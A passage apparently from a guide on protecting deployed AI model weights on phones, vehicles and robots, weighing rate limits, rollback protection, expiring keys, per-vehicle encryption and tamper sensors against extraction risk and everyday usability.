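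The model's answers remain exposed in either design. A phone that generates 20 tokens a second can produce about 3,400 answers of 500 tokens in a day, which a rival could use to train a copy. A limit of 200 answers a day would hardly affect ordinary users and would make collecting that many answers take 17 days, but a rival could get around it by buying 17 phones.

*Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), an internet draft, proposes stricter rules for releasing information that reveals more than an ordinary answer does, such as the model's raw scores for each possible token. It also covers rollback, in which an attacker returns a system to an earlier state. A phone's TEE would need protection against rollback, or the phone's owner could reset the daily count.

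Phones are usually online, so a key could expire every week without much inconvenience, and the developer could require security updates before renewing it. Someone who spends a month at sea would lose access, and developers will differ on whether protecting a fine-tune is worth losing that customer. A company that made its fine-tune in a weekend could reasonably only encrypt the file, while one that spent millions on private data might keep the model on its servers.

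### A vehicle or robot

Remote access is often impossible for vehicles and robots because they may have to work without a connection. NVIDIA's support for confidential computing on its Jetson robotics computers is unconfirmed, so a smaller, less valuable model is the safest choice for now. Secret adapters might help, but their designers haven't tested them on models that control machines.

Vehicles of the same type usually carry the same weights. Giving each vehicle a different encryption key stops a thief from using one vehicle's encrypted file in another, but breaking into any one of them still reveals the model. If a fleet has 50,000 vehicles and each has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of losing its weights in a year, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. A manufacturer should therefore assume that the weights will eventually leak, and choose a model whose loss it could tolerate.

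Expiring keys conflict with safety in vehicles. A vehicle that may be offline for 30 days needs a key that lasts at least that long, and it must not lose its driving model on a motorway when the key expires. The software could finish the current trip and refuse to start the next one, but that would still strand someone who had stopped in a remote place. Keeping a simpler model on board would let the vehicle drive home without the valuable one.

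Tamper sensors raise the same problem, because vehicles shake, overheat and go to independent garages for repair. If each vehicle in that fleet had one false alarm every 20 years, 2,500 would erase their models each year. An army might accept this because an enemy could take apart a captured robot. A company with delivery robots would probably lose more money from the breakdowns than from a rival copying its model, so it could reasonably leave the sensors out.
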